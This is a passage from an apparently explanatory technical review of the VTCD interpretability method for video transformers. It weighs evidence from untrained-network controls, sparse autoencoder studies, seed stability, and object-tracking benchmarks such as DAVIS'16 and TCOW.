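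At least one model, the self-supervised image model DINOv3, is an exception to the trend. It showed no steady growth in matches, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps its internal features close to their earlier statistics, and the authors suspect that this changes how the features are organised. Sharing may therefore depend on the training method, which is a reason to be cautious about calling anything universal in video transformers based on four models.

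The amount of data also mattered. When Dravid and colleagues varied the number of images from 1 to 50,000, the set of matches stabilized only near 50,000. VTCD finds its concepts in 30 videos. A video has many more tokens than an image, but most of them repeat what nearby frames show.

### Readable features from random weights

Untrained networks do much better on another kind of test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model described what activated each feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples had activated it.

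In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the network's input had no consistent connection to the words. A readable description therefore required consistent input but not trained weights.

Random networks can pass this test because they preserve much of the structure of their input. If the input x is a sum of a few features from a long list, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few entries of z are active, and only the directions that represent them have changed. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make such structure easier to extract, but they do not establish which effect explains the results for the language models.

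They did find that one measure, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, separated trained from random networks. In the trained models the spread increased with depth, as features became less tied to single words. In the random ones it stayed low, which suggests that most of their features responded to one or a few words.

The overlap isn't universal either. It was smaller in the smallest Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on one-layer language models and on models trained on chess games in which trained networks clearly scored higher. They conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found learned features, which leaves open whether they do.

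VTCD's concepts also get their names from what they cover. By analogy, a mask that clearly covers a ball isn't evidence that the network learned anything about balls. The shift from positions to objects to events as layers get deeper would be better evidence, because it resembles the measure that did separate trained from random language models. But judging how unusual that shift is would require the same description of an untrained video model.

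### Which result applies to VTCD?

Kowal and colleagues report no controls using untrained networks or misaligned videos, and Kowal's dissertation doesn't add either. Their random crops test whether tubelets make better concepts, but don't test whether matches between models could arise without a shared mechanism.

Untrained video models might match even though untrained neurons do not. Neuron matching depends on individual numbers, and two random networks mix their inputs into those numbers differently. VTCD's clustering depends on distances between keys. The hand and table keys in the earlier example, (2, −2) and (−1, 2), are 5 apart. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (2, 2) and (−2, −1), which are still 5 apart. SLIC would draw the same tubelets, and the factorisation would fit them equally well.

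Two untrained networks with different random weights could have unrelated neurons but similar tubelets, at least in the early layers. How far this similarity extends into the deeper layers has to be measured. If it extends far, many of the matches could appear without training.

Each rival explanation calls for a different control:

| Control | What the compared masks still have in common | Explanation it tests |
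| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the tokens of one model's masks | Their sizes | Lucky overlaps, especially between large masks |
| Compare one model's masks on a video with another's on a different video of the same class | Sizes and favoured places | Grids of position and typical framing |
| Run untrained networks on the same videos | Sizes, places and the contents of the clips | Objects that stand out without learning |
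| Use a classifier that didn't start from the self-supervised VideoMAE | Everything except the inherited weights | Common origin |

The difference between the first two rows matters for VTCD. Dravid and colleagues shuffled individual token positions, which scrambles position along with content. Two neurons that respond to the top left of every picture would lose their match, just like two that respond to dogs. Swapping whole videos would keep each token in its original position. Matches that survived the swap would probably concern position, while matches that disappeared would depend on what happens in the particular clip. This control would also need little extra compute, because it reuses masks that VTCD has already computed.

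Untrained networks are harder to use because CRIS can't rank their concepts properly. The output of a network with random weights is useless to begin with, so masking a concept can hardly make it worse. Heap and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their measures, which makes sense only for a trained model because it compares performance before and after a replacement. For VTCD, a fair comparison could keep a random 15% of the concepts in both the trained and untrained networks, match them at the same threshold, and merge duplicates before counting.

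## Do other ways of finding concepts give the same picture?

SLIC and the factorisation may shape VTCD's concepts as much as the models do. One way to check is to analyse similar models with a different tool. The main alternative is the sparse autoencoder, which represents each token with a few entries from a learned dictionary. It doesn't join neighbouring tokens into regions, so if one of its entries stays active on an object over time, that can't be a result of the joining.

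Sparse autoencoders find features for objects and hands in video, which loosely agrees with VTCD. But nobody seems to have used them to repeat VTCD's comparison of four video models. Work on images and text also suggests that a single run of a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence for claims about individual concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders on video

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, studied two models. One is a VideoMAE trained without labels on Something-Something-v2, like the self-supervised model in VTCD. The other is DINOv2, a self-supervised image model that processes each frame separately. They took the tokens of the last layer, each a vector x of 768 numbers, from 10,000 clips and trained an autoencoder to reproduce them:

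z = TopK( ReLU( W_e (x − b) + c ) )

x̂ = W_d z + b

The encoder W_e gives each of 6,144 dictionary entries a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK sets all but the 64 highest to zero. The decoder W_d holds one direction per entry, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its score. The offsets b and c are learned. Training mainly reduces the squared difference between x and x̂.

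The autoencoder allows up to 64 active entries per token, so it avoids VTCD's limit of one tubelet per token in each head. It also sets no minimum size for the region where an entry is active, which can be a single token.

In DINOv2, Dokme and Vishwanath found an entry that is active on flat surfaces in clips of holding, pushing and pouring. Another is active in clips of "Pushing [something] off the table", mostly at the pushing hand. The second resembles VTCD's hand concepts, but such clear links to an action are unusual. For each of the standard autoencoder's top 50 entries, they examined the eight clips that activated it most. On average, the most common action appeared in 1.36 of the eight clips, where the lowest possible value is 1.

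They trained a separate dictionary for each model and didn't match entries between the two dictionaries, so their study doesn't test whether the models share concepts.

### Entries that flicker

The autoencoder encodes each token independently of its neighbours, which makes its dictionary entries unsteady over time. An entry for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, inactive in frame 4 and active again in frame 6. Dokme and Vishwanath measured the correlation between a feature's value in one frame and its value in the next. It averaged 0.435 for DINOv2's own features and 0.277 for the dictionary entries, a drop of 36%.

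They attribute this to the hard cutoff in TopK. Suppose only one entry can be active, and a token scores 0.51 for "hand" and 0.49 for "sleeve". If the two scores swap in the next frame, the active entry switches even though the token has hardly changed. The flicker is therefore not evidence that the model loses track of the hand. VTCD has the opposite bias, since SLIC favours regions that continue from one time step to the next.

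The remedy is a second training objective, which rewards similar codes at the same position in consecutive frames:

L = − average of log [ exp( s(z_t,p , z_t+1,p) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( s(z_t,p , z_t+1,j) / τ ) ]

Here z_t,p is the code at position p in frame t, s is the cosine similarity of two codes, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens in the batch. The loss is small when a code is closer to its successor at the same position than to the other candidates. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss separates the successor from the other candidates. Some versions also use Matryoshka grouping, which trains the first fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the token without the rest.

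| DINOv2 on Something-Something-v2 | Reconstruction (R²) | Correlation between frames | Accuracy in classifying actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own features | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With the temporal objective | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With the temporal objective and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

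R², the share of the variation in the features that the reconstruction captures, is 28% for the steadiest version instead of 45%. Simply smoothing the standard autoencoder's entries over time was much worse, cutting accuracy from 19.1% to about 7%.

In the last row, the dictionary entries are steadier than the features they are supposed to describe, and at least some of that steadiness must come from the training objective. The objective rewards steadiness at a fixed position, not on a moving object. If a ball rolls from one token to the next, the loss pushes the first token's code to stay the same after the ball has left. The objective therefore favors entries that stay on a stationary object, such as a table, over entries that follow a moving one.

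### Removing ten entries

Dokme and Vishwanath also tested which entries matter for recognising actions. They trained a linear classifier on the entries, set the ten with the largest weights to zero, and measured accuracy again without retraining. With the temporal objective, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%. Setting ten random entries to zero did not lower accuracy.

The comparison with random entries shows that the classifier relies heavily on a few entries. But 9.3 points is the largest loss Dokme and Vishwanath report for removing ten entries. The standard autoencoder lost only 1.0 point, and for each type of autoencoder they reported the version most sensitive to removal. Accuracy was also higher without the top 100 entries (16.1%) than without the top ten (10.9%). If the loss came only from missing information, removing more entries should not help. They mention interactions between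 positive and negative weights, which suggests that removing ten entries lowers accuracy partly by unbalancing the classifier.

This test also differs from VTCD's masking method, CRIS, which removes features inside a video model and measures that model's own performance. Here, a separate classifier is trained afterwards on the dictionary's entries, and DINOv2 always runs intact. The test can therefore show what the classifier uses, but not what DINOv2 or VideoMAE uses.

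### A score that can't be compared across models

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to claims about several models. Researchers often check whether an entry has a single meaning by collecting the clips that activate it most and measuring how similar they are. The usual score is the average cosine similarity between those clips, giving more weight to clips that activate the entry more strongly. Researchers normally compute the similarities from the features of the model under study.

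By this measure, VideoMAE's entries looked far purer than DINOv2's. Dokme and Vishwanath then recomputed the scores for the same entries using CLIP's features to compare the clips:

| Standard autoencoder | Similarity in the model's own features | Similarity in CLIP's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VideoMAE | 0.973 | 0.680 |
| DINOv2 | 0.365 | 0.681 |

The gap disappears, so it probably reflects how each model spreads clips out rather than how meaningful its entries are. For example, if all clip vectors in a model share a large common part, two of them might be (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though their second numbers are opposite. Without the common part, they would be (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. In a model with such a large common part, almost any set of clips would appear to have a single meaning.

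The CLIP scores don't establish that the two models are equally interpretable either. All 12 combinations of model and autoencoder scored between 0.668 and 0.683, so the measure may be insensitive. The table also has no score for randomly chosen clips, which would show whether 0.68 is high.

VTCD's R-score avoids this problem because it compares masks, which mark positions in the video that are the same for every model. Its other steps don't, because the silhouette score that helps set the number of concepts depends on distances between one model's keys, and CRIS measures each model with its own loss or accuracy. So a higher silhouette or importance score in one model than in another isn't evidence that its concepts are clearer or more important.

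### One dictionary for several models

VTCD finds concepts in each model first and looks for matches afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reverses this by training one set of entries for several models from the start. The paper covers three image models: DINOv2, a classifier called ViT, and SigLIP, which learned from images and captions. Each model i has its own encoder E_i and its own decoder D_j is available for every model j, but all of them use the same 6,144 entries. At each training step, one randomly chosen model supplies the code, and every decoder has to reconstruct its own model's features from it:

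L = Σ_j ‖ A_j − E_i(A_i) D_j ‖

A_i holds model i's features for a batch of images. Suppose ViT supplies the code for a patch of yellow cloth, and entry 12 of that code is active. The loss is lowest if entry 12 also helps to reconstruct DINOv2's and SigLIP's features for that patch, so training pushes entry 12 to represent something that all three models encode there.

Successfully predicting one model's features from another's is better evidence of shared information than overlapping masks. The predictions were only slightly better than using the average features. In a later comparison on the same three models, *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) reports an R² of 0.61 when a universal autoencoder reconstructed a model's features from its own code and 0.20 when the code came from another model.

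*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that more than 1,000 entries are active about equally often in all three models. This alone is weak evidence of shared concepts, since an entry could be active on equally many patches in each model without any patch in common. A stricter measure counts the patches on which all three models activate an entry at once. These made up 50–80% of all activations for roughly the 100 most important entries, and the share declined gradually after that.

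The paper concludes that the most important concepts are also the most widely shared, based on a correlation of 0.63 between an entry's importance and the number of patches on which all three models activate it. Part of this correlation is automatic, because importance here is the squared length of an entry's average contribution to the reconstruction. An entry that is active twice as often at the same strength therefore has four times the importance, and it also has more chances to be active in all three models together. This measure also differs from CRIS, which tries to measure importance for the model's output rather than for the reconstruction.

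Joint training and later matching have different blind spots:

| | What it can miss | What it builds in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching afterwards, as in VTCD | Concepts that one model splits between heads, or that the clustering divides differently in two models | The shapes that the clustering favours, and the cutoffs for importance and overlap |
| One joint dictionary | Features that only one model has, or that add little to the reconstruction | Pressure on every entry to serve all the models |

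Because joint training pushes the models to share entries, a shared entry may stand for different things in different models. If every yellow object in the training images were also round, one entry could stand for "yellow" in ViT and "round" in SigLIP, because each predicts the other. Revealing the difference would take images that separate the two, such as yellow squares. Even with joint training, some entries were active almost only in one model. In DINOv2, these included several for lines that converge in the distance, and in SigLIP, one for both star shapes and the word "star".

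Later methods build in even more agreement. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds up each entry's scores across all the models and keeps the same top entries for every model. It reports a concept alignment of 0.80 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.22 for a universal autoencoder. This makes the dictionary easier to use, but the method forces the same entries to be active in every model, so that overlap is no longer a finding. For example, an entry that scores 10 in one model and 0.1 in another can be selected for both.

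Zhu and Luo use one shared dictionary and a private one for each model, so in principle their method can measure how much is shared. The shared dictionary alone reached an R² of 0.54, and adding the private ones raised it only to 0.60. But one term in their loss explicitly rewards reconstruction from the shared part alone, so the large shared part is partly a result of how they designed the training. They compare the 0.54 with the universal autoencoder's 0.20, but the 0.54 comes from reconstructing a model from its own code, while the 0.20 comes from reconstructing it from another model's code.

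None of these three papers applies its method to video transformers, and no video version seems to have appeared by late 2026. Such a version would need tokens that correspond across models. For images, resizing DINOv2's grid of tokens was enough, but each VideoMAE token covers two frames, while each TCOW token covers only one. TCOW's tokens also can't draw on later frames. If a VideoMAE token encodes what happens at the end of the clip, a code from TCOW's early tokens could reconstruct that information only where earlier frames make the ending predictable. Failures to reconstruct could be as informative as matches, since they would show what one model represents and another doesn't.

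### The same data with a different seed

All these methods start from random numbers, which can change the concepts they find. The most detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched dictionary entries across each pair to maximize average similarity, and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries were shared in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 entries. Many of the unshared entries were still easy to interpret.

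Image models show the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries of 2,000 entries on DINOv2 and measured the average cosine similarity between the best-matching entries of different runs. They included convex factorisation, the type of method that VTCD uses to group tubelets:

| Method on DINOv2 | Variation captured | Similarity between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
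| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal autoencoder applies the main constraint of convex factorisation by requiring every dictionary entry to be close to a weighted average of real data points. This makes the results of separate training runs far more alike, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy.

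This is the best available evidence, though indirect, that VTCD's factorisation step is fairly stable. Fel and colleagues factorised millions of individual tokens into 2,000 concepts, while VTCD factorises a few hundred averaged tubelets into far fewer. Some entries in the convex dictionary were also near-duplicates, with cosine similarity of up to 0.999, and most of the dictionary's variation lay along a handful of directions. If many entries point almost the same way, two runs can match well without agreeing on 2,000 separate concepts.

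In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, only 23% of the universal entries for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in a dictionary trained on that model alone. The paper takes this low overlap to mean that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But two dictionaries trained separately on the same model with different seeds also differ a good deal, so the comparison needs the overlap between two such dictionaries as a baseline.

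### Different entries, same subspace

An entry that doesn't reappear with a new seed may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable entries changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones because the unstable ones were less active.

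The unstable entries differed between runs, but together they covered much the same directions. Similarly, one person can describe places on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by how far north-east and north-west, and both will describe the same plane with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 known features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane, but an individual entry for it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that entries can be unstable for this reason, but not that every unstable entry in a real model is.

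This makes a missing match in VTCD hard to interpret. One run might divide a scene into "hand" and "object", and another into "hand with object" and "object alone". The individual masks would overlap less, even though the two sets of concept centres could span the same plane. Within one model, researchers could check this by comparing the planes. Across models, they would first have to learn a mapping from one model's keys to the other's, because the keys have different coordinates.

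Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable entries almost disappeared, even though automatic descriptions could still score highly. Stability across seeds was therefore a better sign of learning than a good description. Stability might not work as well for VTCD, because blocks that come from the position codes could be stable even in an untrained model.

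### Dictionaries that stay close to random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined how much training a dictionary needs to score well. Its main tests used the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one baseline, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a stricter one, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values and only the encoder was trained.

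To score interpretability, they tested automatic descriptions of the entries, much as Heap and colleagues did. The dictionaries that stayed close to random scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. The gaps were also small on some other tests:

| Gemma 2 2B, one type of autoencoder | Fully trained | Close to random | Fixed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
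| Detecting a concept with a single entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing.

Dictionary entries kept "close to random" can still learn a lot. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so each entry can turn a long way towards a real feature. The encoder can also learn freely. The fixed dictionaries are a stricter control. They did clearly worse than the trained ones at reconstruction and at changing facts, and came close only at detecting concepts.

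There is less evidence from vision. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP using the images that activated their entries. Some trained entries were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Dokme and Vishwanath tried a fixed random decoder on video features. It captured much less of the variation than a learned decoder, with an R² of 0.578 compared with 0.910 on features averaged over each clip, but action accuracy was almost the same, at 19.6% and 19.7%. Their accuracy figures are therefore no evidence that the decoder learned meaningful directions.

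### What follows for a single run of VTCD

VTCD's concepts probably depend less on the seed than dictionaries learned from language models do. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between small dictionaries than between large ones, and VTCD has only a few concepts in each head. SLIC also starts from a regular grid, so it produces the same tubelets for a given model and video. But the k-means initialisation of the factorisation, the random sets in CRIS and the choice of 30 videos can all vary.

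Even fairly stable concepts can produce unstable matches, because a match needs one concept from each of four models. If each concept had a 90% chance of reappearing in a new run, independently of the others, all four would reappear 66% of the time, and about 26 of the 40 matches would remain. With a 75% chance, about 13 would remain. Since most of the matches are just above the 15% threshold, small changes in the masks could remove other matches and add new ones.

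Stable averages wouldn't show that a method finds the same concepts each time it is run. Dokme and Vishwanath repeated their training with three seeds, and the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 0.3 points, but the entries may still have differed between seeds. Likewise, a second run of VTCD could again find 40 matches, but for different concepts than the first run.

Repeated runs would also make the R-scores easier to interpret. Researchers could run VTCD several times on the same model and videos, then measure how well each concept's mask overlaps with its best match in another run. If two runs on TCOW overlapped by only 30%, a 25% overlap between TCOW and InternVideo would be close to the most the method could detect. If the runs on TCOW overlapped by 90%, the same 25% would point to a real difference between the models.

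## Do the object-tracking concepts track objects?

Even a concept that recurs in every run may not do what its name suggests. The project page, *VTCD*, lists two of the four-model matches under the heading "Object Tracking". This could mean only that the mask follows an object from frame to frame. It could also mean that a researcher could build a tracker from the features, because the object's tokens in one frame resemble its tokens in the next. Or it could mean that the model itself represents the object's identity over time, and treats a ball that rolls out from behind a box as the same ball that rolled behind it.

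A mask can follow an object even when neither of the stronger claims is true. If a clip shows one white ball on a dark table, a mask of everything white follows the ball perfectly. If the clip shows two white balls, the same mask covers both and doesn't distinguish between them. Most of the evidence for tracking concepts comes from clips like the first.

### The DAVIS'16 test

Kowal and colleagues measured how well VTCD's object concepts outline objects on DAVIS'16, a benchmark of short videos with a hand-drawn mask of the main moving object in every frame. They left out TCOW, which was trained to outline objects. They also tried refining the concepts' masks with Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines an object when given a box or a few points.

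| Model | Overlap of VTCD's masks with the true masks | After refinement by SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised VideoMAE | 45.0% | 68.1% |
| VideoMAE classifier | 43.1% | 66.6% |
| InternVideo | 45.8% | 68.0% |

VTCD finds concepts without labels, but Kowal and colleagues used labels to choose which concepts to evaluate here. They first ran VTCD on the training videos, compared every concept with the true masks, and noted which heads held the best ones. They then ran VTCD on the validation videos in those heads only and, for each video, kept the concept that best overlapped the true mask in the first frame. Using that mask is fair because the benchmark supplies it. But because the concept was chosen from many for its overlap in the first frame, only the later frames test whether it stays on the object.

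SLIC and the factorisation, rather than the model, may be what keeps a concept's mask on an object throughout a video. DAVIS videos have 25 to 104 frames and VideoMAE takes 16 at a time, so covering every frame takes two to seven separate runs per video. Kowal and colleagues joined the features from successive runs and used SLIC to draw tubelets across the joins. No attention head connects frames from different runs, so only SLIC and the factorisation can continue a mask from one run to the next.

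The table has no baseline. Running the same selection on an untrained network, or on an image model that processes each frame separately, would show how much of the 45% depends on training with video. *Lucid Data Dreaming for Video Object Segmentation* (2017) gives scores for some simple methods on the same benchmark. They are only roughly comparable to VTCD's scores, because they cover all 50 videos or other subsets, and VTCD's cover only the validation videos.

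| Simple method | Overlap on DAVIS'16 |
| --- | --- |
| Shift the first mask along with the estimated motion of the pixels | 32.1% |
| Mark the region of each frame that stands out most | 32.7% |
| Fill in the true bounding box | 45.1% |
| Refine the true bounding box by colour | 67.3% |
| Mark the region whose motion stands out most | 70.7% |

VTCD's masks score about as well as a filled-in box around the object, and refinement raises both to nearly the same score. This fits Kowal and colleagues' explanation that the masks are in roughly the right place but too coarse. For each frame, they gave SAM the smallest box around VTCD's mask and two random points near the mask's centre. SAM could hardly have reached 68% if those prompts had often missed the object. SAM processed each frame separately, so the extra 22 to 24 points come from better outlines rather than better tracking.

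The last row of the table casts doubt on DAVIS'16 as a test of tracking. Marking whatever moves most conspicuously scores 70.7%, even though this method ignores the first-frame mask. It scores only about 36% on two other datasets in the same paper, so those would have been harder tests for VTCD. InternVideo adds to the doubt because it has the highest score of the three models before refinement, even though Kowal and colleagues single it out for its limited modelling of time. DAVIS'16 probably measures mainly how well a model's features separate an object from its background.

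### The target and the container in TCOW

TCOW should be the easiest place to find a tracking concept. Kowal and colleagues compared its best-fitting concepts with the true masks of the target, the object in front of it, and the container around it. They write that VTCD reaches "up to 94%" of the full model's performance, but that figure is for containers.

| | Random crops | Best VTCD concept | TCOW's own output | Concept's score as a share of TCOW's |
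| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 3.0% | 19.2% | 36.8% | 52% |
| Object in front | 31.5% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 91% |
| Container | 43.3% | 73.8% | 78.2% | 94% |

TCOW's scores in this table are identical to those that Van Hoorick and colleagues report for 27 scripted scenes. In these scenes, an object falls into a container, and a sliding box then pushes the container away. Their paper also tests other methods on the same scenes. Copying the first-frame mask into every later frame scores 7.8% on the target, so random crops, at 3.0%, are a weak baseline. AOT, a tracker that relies mainly on appearance, scores 22.5% with no further training, which is higher than the best VTCD concept, but it scores 0.9% in the frames where the target is hidden.

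One of Van Hoorick and colleagues' rules uses the true masks to follow the target perfectly until something hides it completely, then marks the hiding object instead. It scores 32.5% on the target, so a concept could reach 19.2% without ever covering a hidden target. Kowal and colleagues don't split the score into visible and hidden frames, so it is unknown whether any of the 19.2% comes from tracking hidden targets, the part of the task that makes TCOW unusual.

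Some of the shortfall on the target is due to VTCD's coarse masks, which are made of whole tokens. The smallest such mask that contains a 24-by-24-pixel target (576 pixels) covers 1,024 pixels, so its intersection over union with the target is at most 56%. TCOW's output has no such limit, and coarse masks reduce the overlap much less for large containers.

The high container score is weak evidence that the model tracks the hidden object. The copy of TCOW trained only on visible pixels scores 76.3% on containers, nearly as much as the full model, although it can hardly locate hidden targets. The scenes contain only five to seven objects, so finding the right container is not hard, and a visible container is then no harder to follow than any other visible object.

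### Look-alikes and containers

Kowal and colleagues interpret TCOW's most important concept, which covers the target and similar-looking objects at similar positions, as a first step towards telling them apart in later layers. They may be right, but VTCD would produce the same mask if the keys in the concept's attention head encoded only appearance and position, since the target and its look-alikes would then have similar keys. In that case, the concept would show that TCOW has not yet told them apart.

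The case for a later separation of the target from distractors depends on the second concept, in layer 9, but descriptions of this concept conflict. The main text and project page describe it as following the target throughout the video, while its figure caption describes both top concepts as tracking several objects, including distractors. If the caption is right, neither of TCOW's two most important concepts singles out the target. TCOW's output often does, so the model must make this distinction somewhere, perhaps across several heads.

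Image transformers have a related weakness. They encode whether two patches belong to the same object, but *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) reports that this signal separates two objects of the same class less reliably than two of different classes.

The container concepts in the self-supervised VideoMAE cover a container before anything drops into it, possibly just because it already looks like a container. VideoMAE learned to reconstruct thousands of clips of household objects, and features for an open vessel on a table would help with that whether or not anything falls in. SLIC also tends to keep a stationary bowl in one tubelet, so a mask that covers the bowl after the drop will usually cover it before.

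A clip with two identical bowls would distinguish between these explanations. If the mask covers both bowls, appearance is enough to explain it. If it covers only the bowl that later receives the object, the model has used that later event, which is possible because its tokens contain information from the whole clip. Cutting the clip just before the object drops into the bowl should then make the mask cover both bowls or neither.

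### An image model that carries masks through video

Appearance and position can go a long way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Image Diffusion Models Exhibit Emergent Temporal Propagation in Videos*, built a tracker called DRIFT from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Theirs had learned from captioned still images and had never received a video. In normal use, its attention heads compare tokens within one picture. Kim and colleagues took the queries from one frame and the keys from the frame before:

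A = softmax( Q_t K_(t−1)ᵀ / √d )

M_t = A M_(t−1)

M_t is the mask in frame t, with a value between 0 and 1 for every token. Each token in the new frame gets the attention-weighted average of the old mask values. Suppose a token on a ball gives 80% of its attention to the ball's tokens in the previous frame and 20% to the table. Its new value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the ball keeps its label as it moves. In practice, Kim and colleagues averaged over several heads and layers and used the first frame and several recent ones.

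DRIFT's masks overlap the true ones by 83.7% on DAVIS'16, and by 87.2% with SAM. DINO, a self-supervised image model, gets 80.4% from its own features with the same kind of propagation. VTCD's concepts, which come from models trained on video, get 43 to 46%. So masks can stay on objects through a video without any video training, and far more accurately than VTCD's do. This doesn't mean the video models' features are worse, because VTCD was not designed as a tracker and its masks are much coarser.

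Part of DRIFT's accuracy comes from tuning. For each video, Kim and colleagues adjusted the model's text input and the weights of its heads until the first-frame mask reproduced itself within that frame. They measured the effect on DAVIS 2017, which can have several objects per video, with a score that averages overlap and the accuracy of the outline:

| Version of DRIFT | Score on DAVIS 2017 |
| --- | --- |
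| No tuning, random noise added to the frames | 71.1 |
| No tuning, noise computed by the model itself | 71.8 |
| With tuned text input and head weights | 74.8 |
| With SAM as well | 81.3 |

Even the simplest version scores about the same as DINO, at 71.4. Giving the model the object's name, such as "dog", instead of empty text raised the score by only 0.1 points, so the matching hardly depends on the name.

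Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's attention encodes "transferable motion cues" and supports temporal reasoning. The results fit equally well with a more modest reading, that the model is good at matching similar parts of different pictures and that the surrounding procedure supplies all the temporal information. This procedure orders the frames, passes the mask from each frame to the next, and limits how far away a match can be. The distance limit helps when objects look alike. If a token on the tracked ball divides its attention evenly between two identical balls, 40% each, its mask value drops to 0.4, and so does that of a token on the other ball. Ignoring distant matches restores the difference between them, as long as the balls are far apart.

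DRIFT does much worse on longer videos, with the same combined score falling from 85.0 on DAVIS'16 to 48.3 on a benchmark of long videos. XMem, a tracker trained on labelled video that also keeps a memory of earlier frames, scores 91.5 on DAVIS'16 and 89.8 on the long videos. Training on labelled video isn't enough by itself to do well on long videos, since CFBI, another tracker trained that way, scores only 53.5 on them.

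This weakens the argument based on the matches across the four models. InternVideo and TCOW both started from image-trained weights, and VTCD itself adds continuity by joining neighbouring tokens. If each model had features good enough to pick a rolling object out of a still frame, one would expect a mask that follows the object in all four.

### Layers and heads that match points

Studies of video diffusion models go further by looking for the parts of a network that link an object's positions in different frames, though none of them examined VTCD's four models. In *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, Nam, Son and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffTrack, which measures these links while a model generates a video. They mainly studied CogVideoX-2B, a text-to-video model with 30 layers that removes noise in 50 steps.

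They had the model generate 50 videos of moving objects and 50 of static scenes with a moving camera, and used an existing tracker, CoTracker, to produce reference tracks. At every layer and step, they compared the query of a point in the first frame with all the keys in a later frame and took the best match as the model's prediction. They also measured how strongly the point attended to its match, and how much of its attention went to other frames instead of its own frame or the text. A layer could only rank highly if it did well on all three measures.

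A few layers tracked points best, especially layers 13, 17 and 21. With layer 17 at the last denoising step, 63.5% of the predicted points on the object videos were within 8 pixels of the reference, compared with about 17% when averaging over all layers at that step. Matching queries with keys also worked better than comparing the layer's output features.

Some layers made confident but wrong matches. Their queries and keys mostly encoded position, so a point in the first frame matched the same place in every later frame, even if the object had moved. A VTCD mask from such a layer could still look like a tracking concept if the object did not move.

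Nam and colleagues then applied the method to real videos with hand-labelled points, from the TAP-Vid benchmark. Accuracy is the share of points placed within 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels of the labelled position, averaged over the five distances. On the DAVIS part of the benchmark, CogVideoX-2B reached 46.3% and the larger 5B version 46.9%, compared with 42.1% for the image model DINOv2. A version of CogVideoX-2B fine-tuned on 10 million videos to animate a given picture fell to 16.4%, so more training on video can make a model's features worse for tracking. Nam and colleagues attribute the drop to training that favours preserving the first frame over movement.

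They also tested whether the selected layers affect what the model generates. They set the attention between frames to zero in layers 13, 17 and 21, which degraded the motion, and then steered generation away from the degraded result. Twenty-five people compared the steered videos with ordinary ones and preferred the steered motion 85% of the time for the 2B model and 59% for the 5B model. This is evidence that the layers have a causal role, and there is no such evidence for VTCD's matched concepts. But setting that attention to zero removes everything these layers pass between frames, including colour and texture, so the test can't show that the layers keep track of which object is which.

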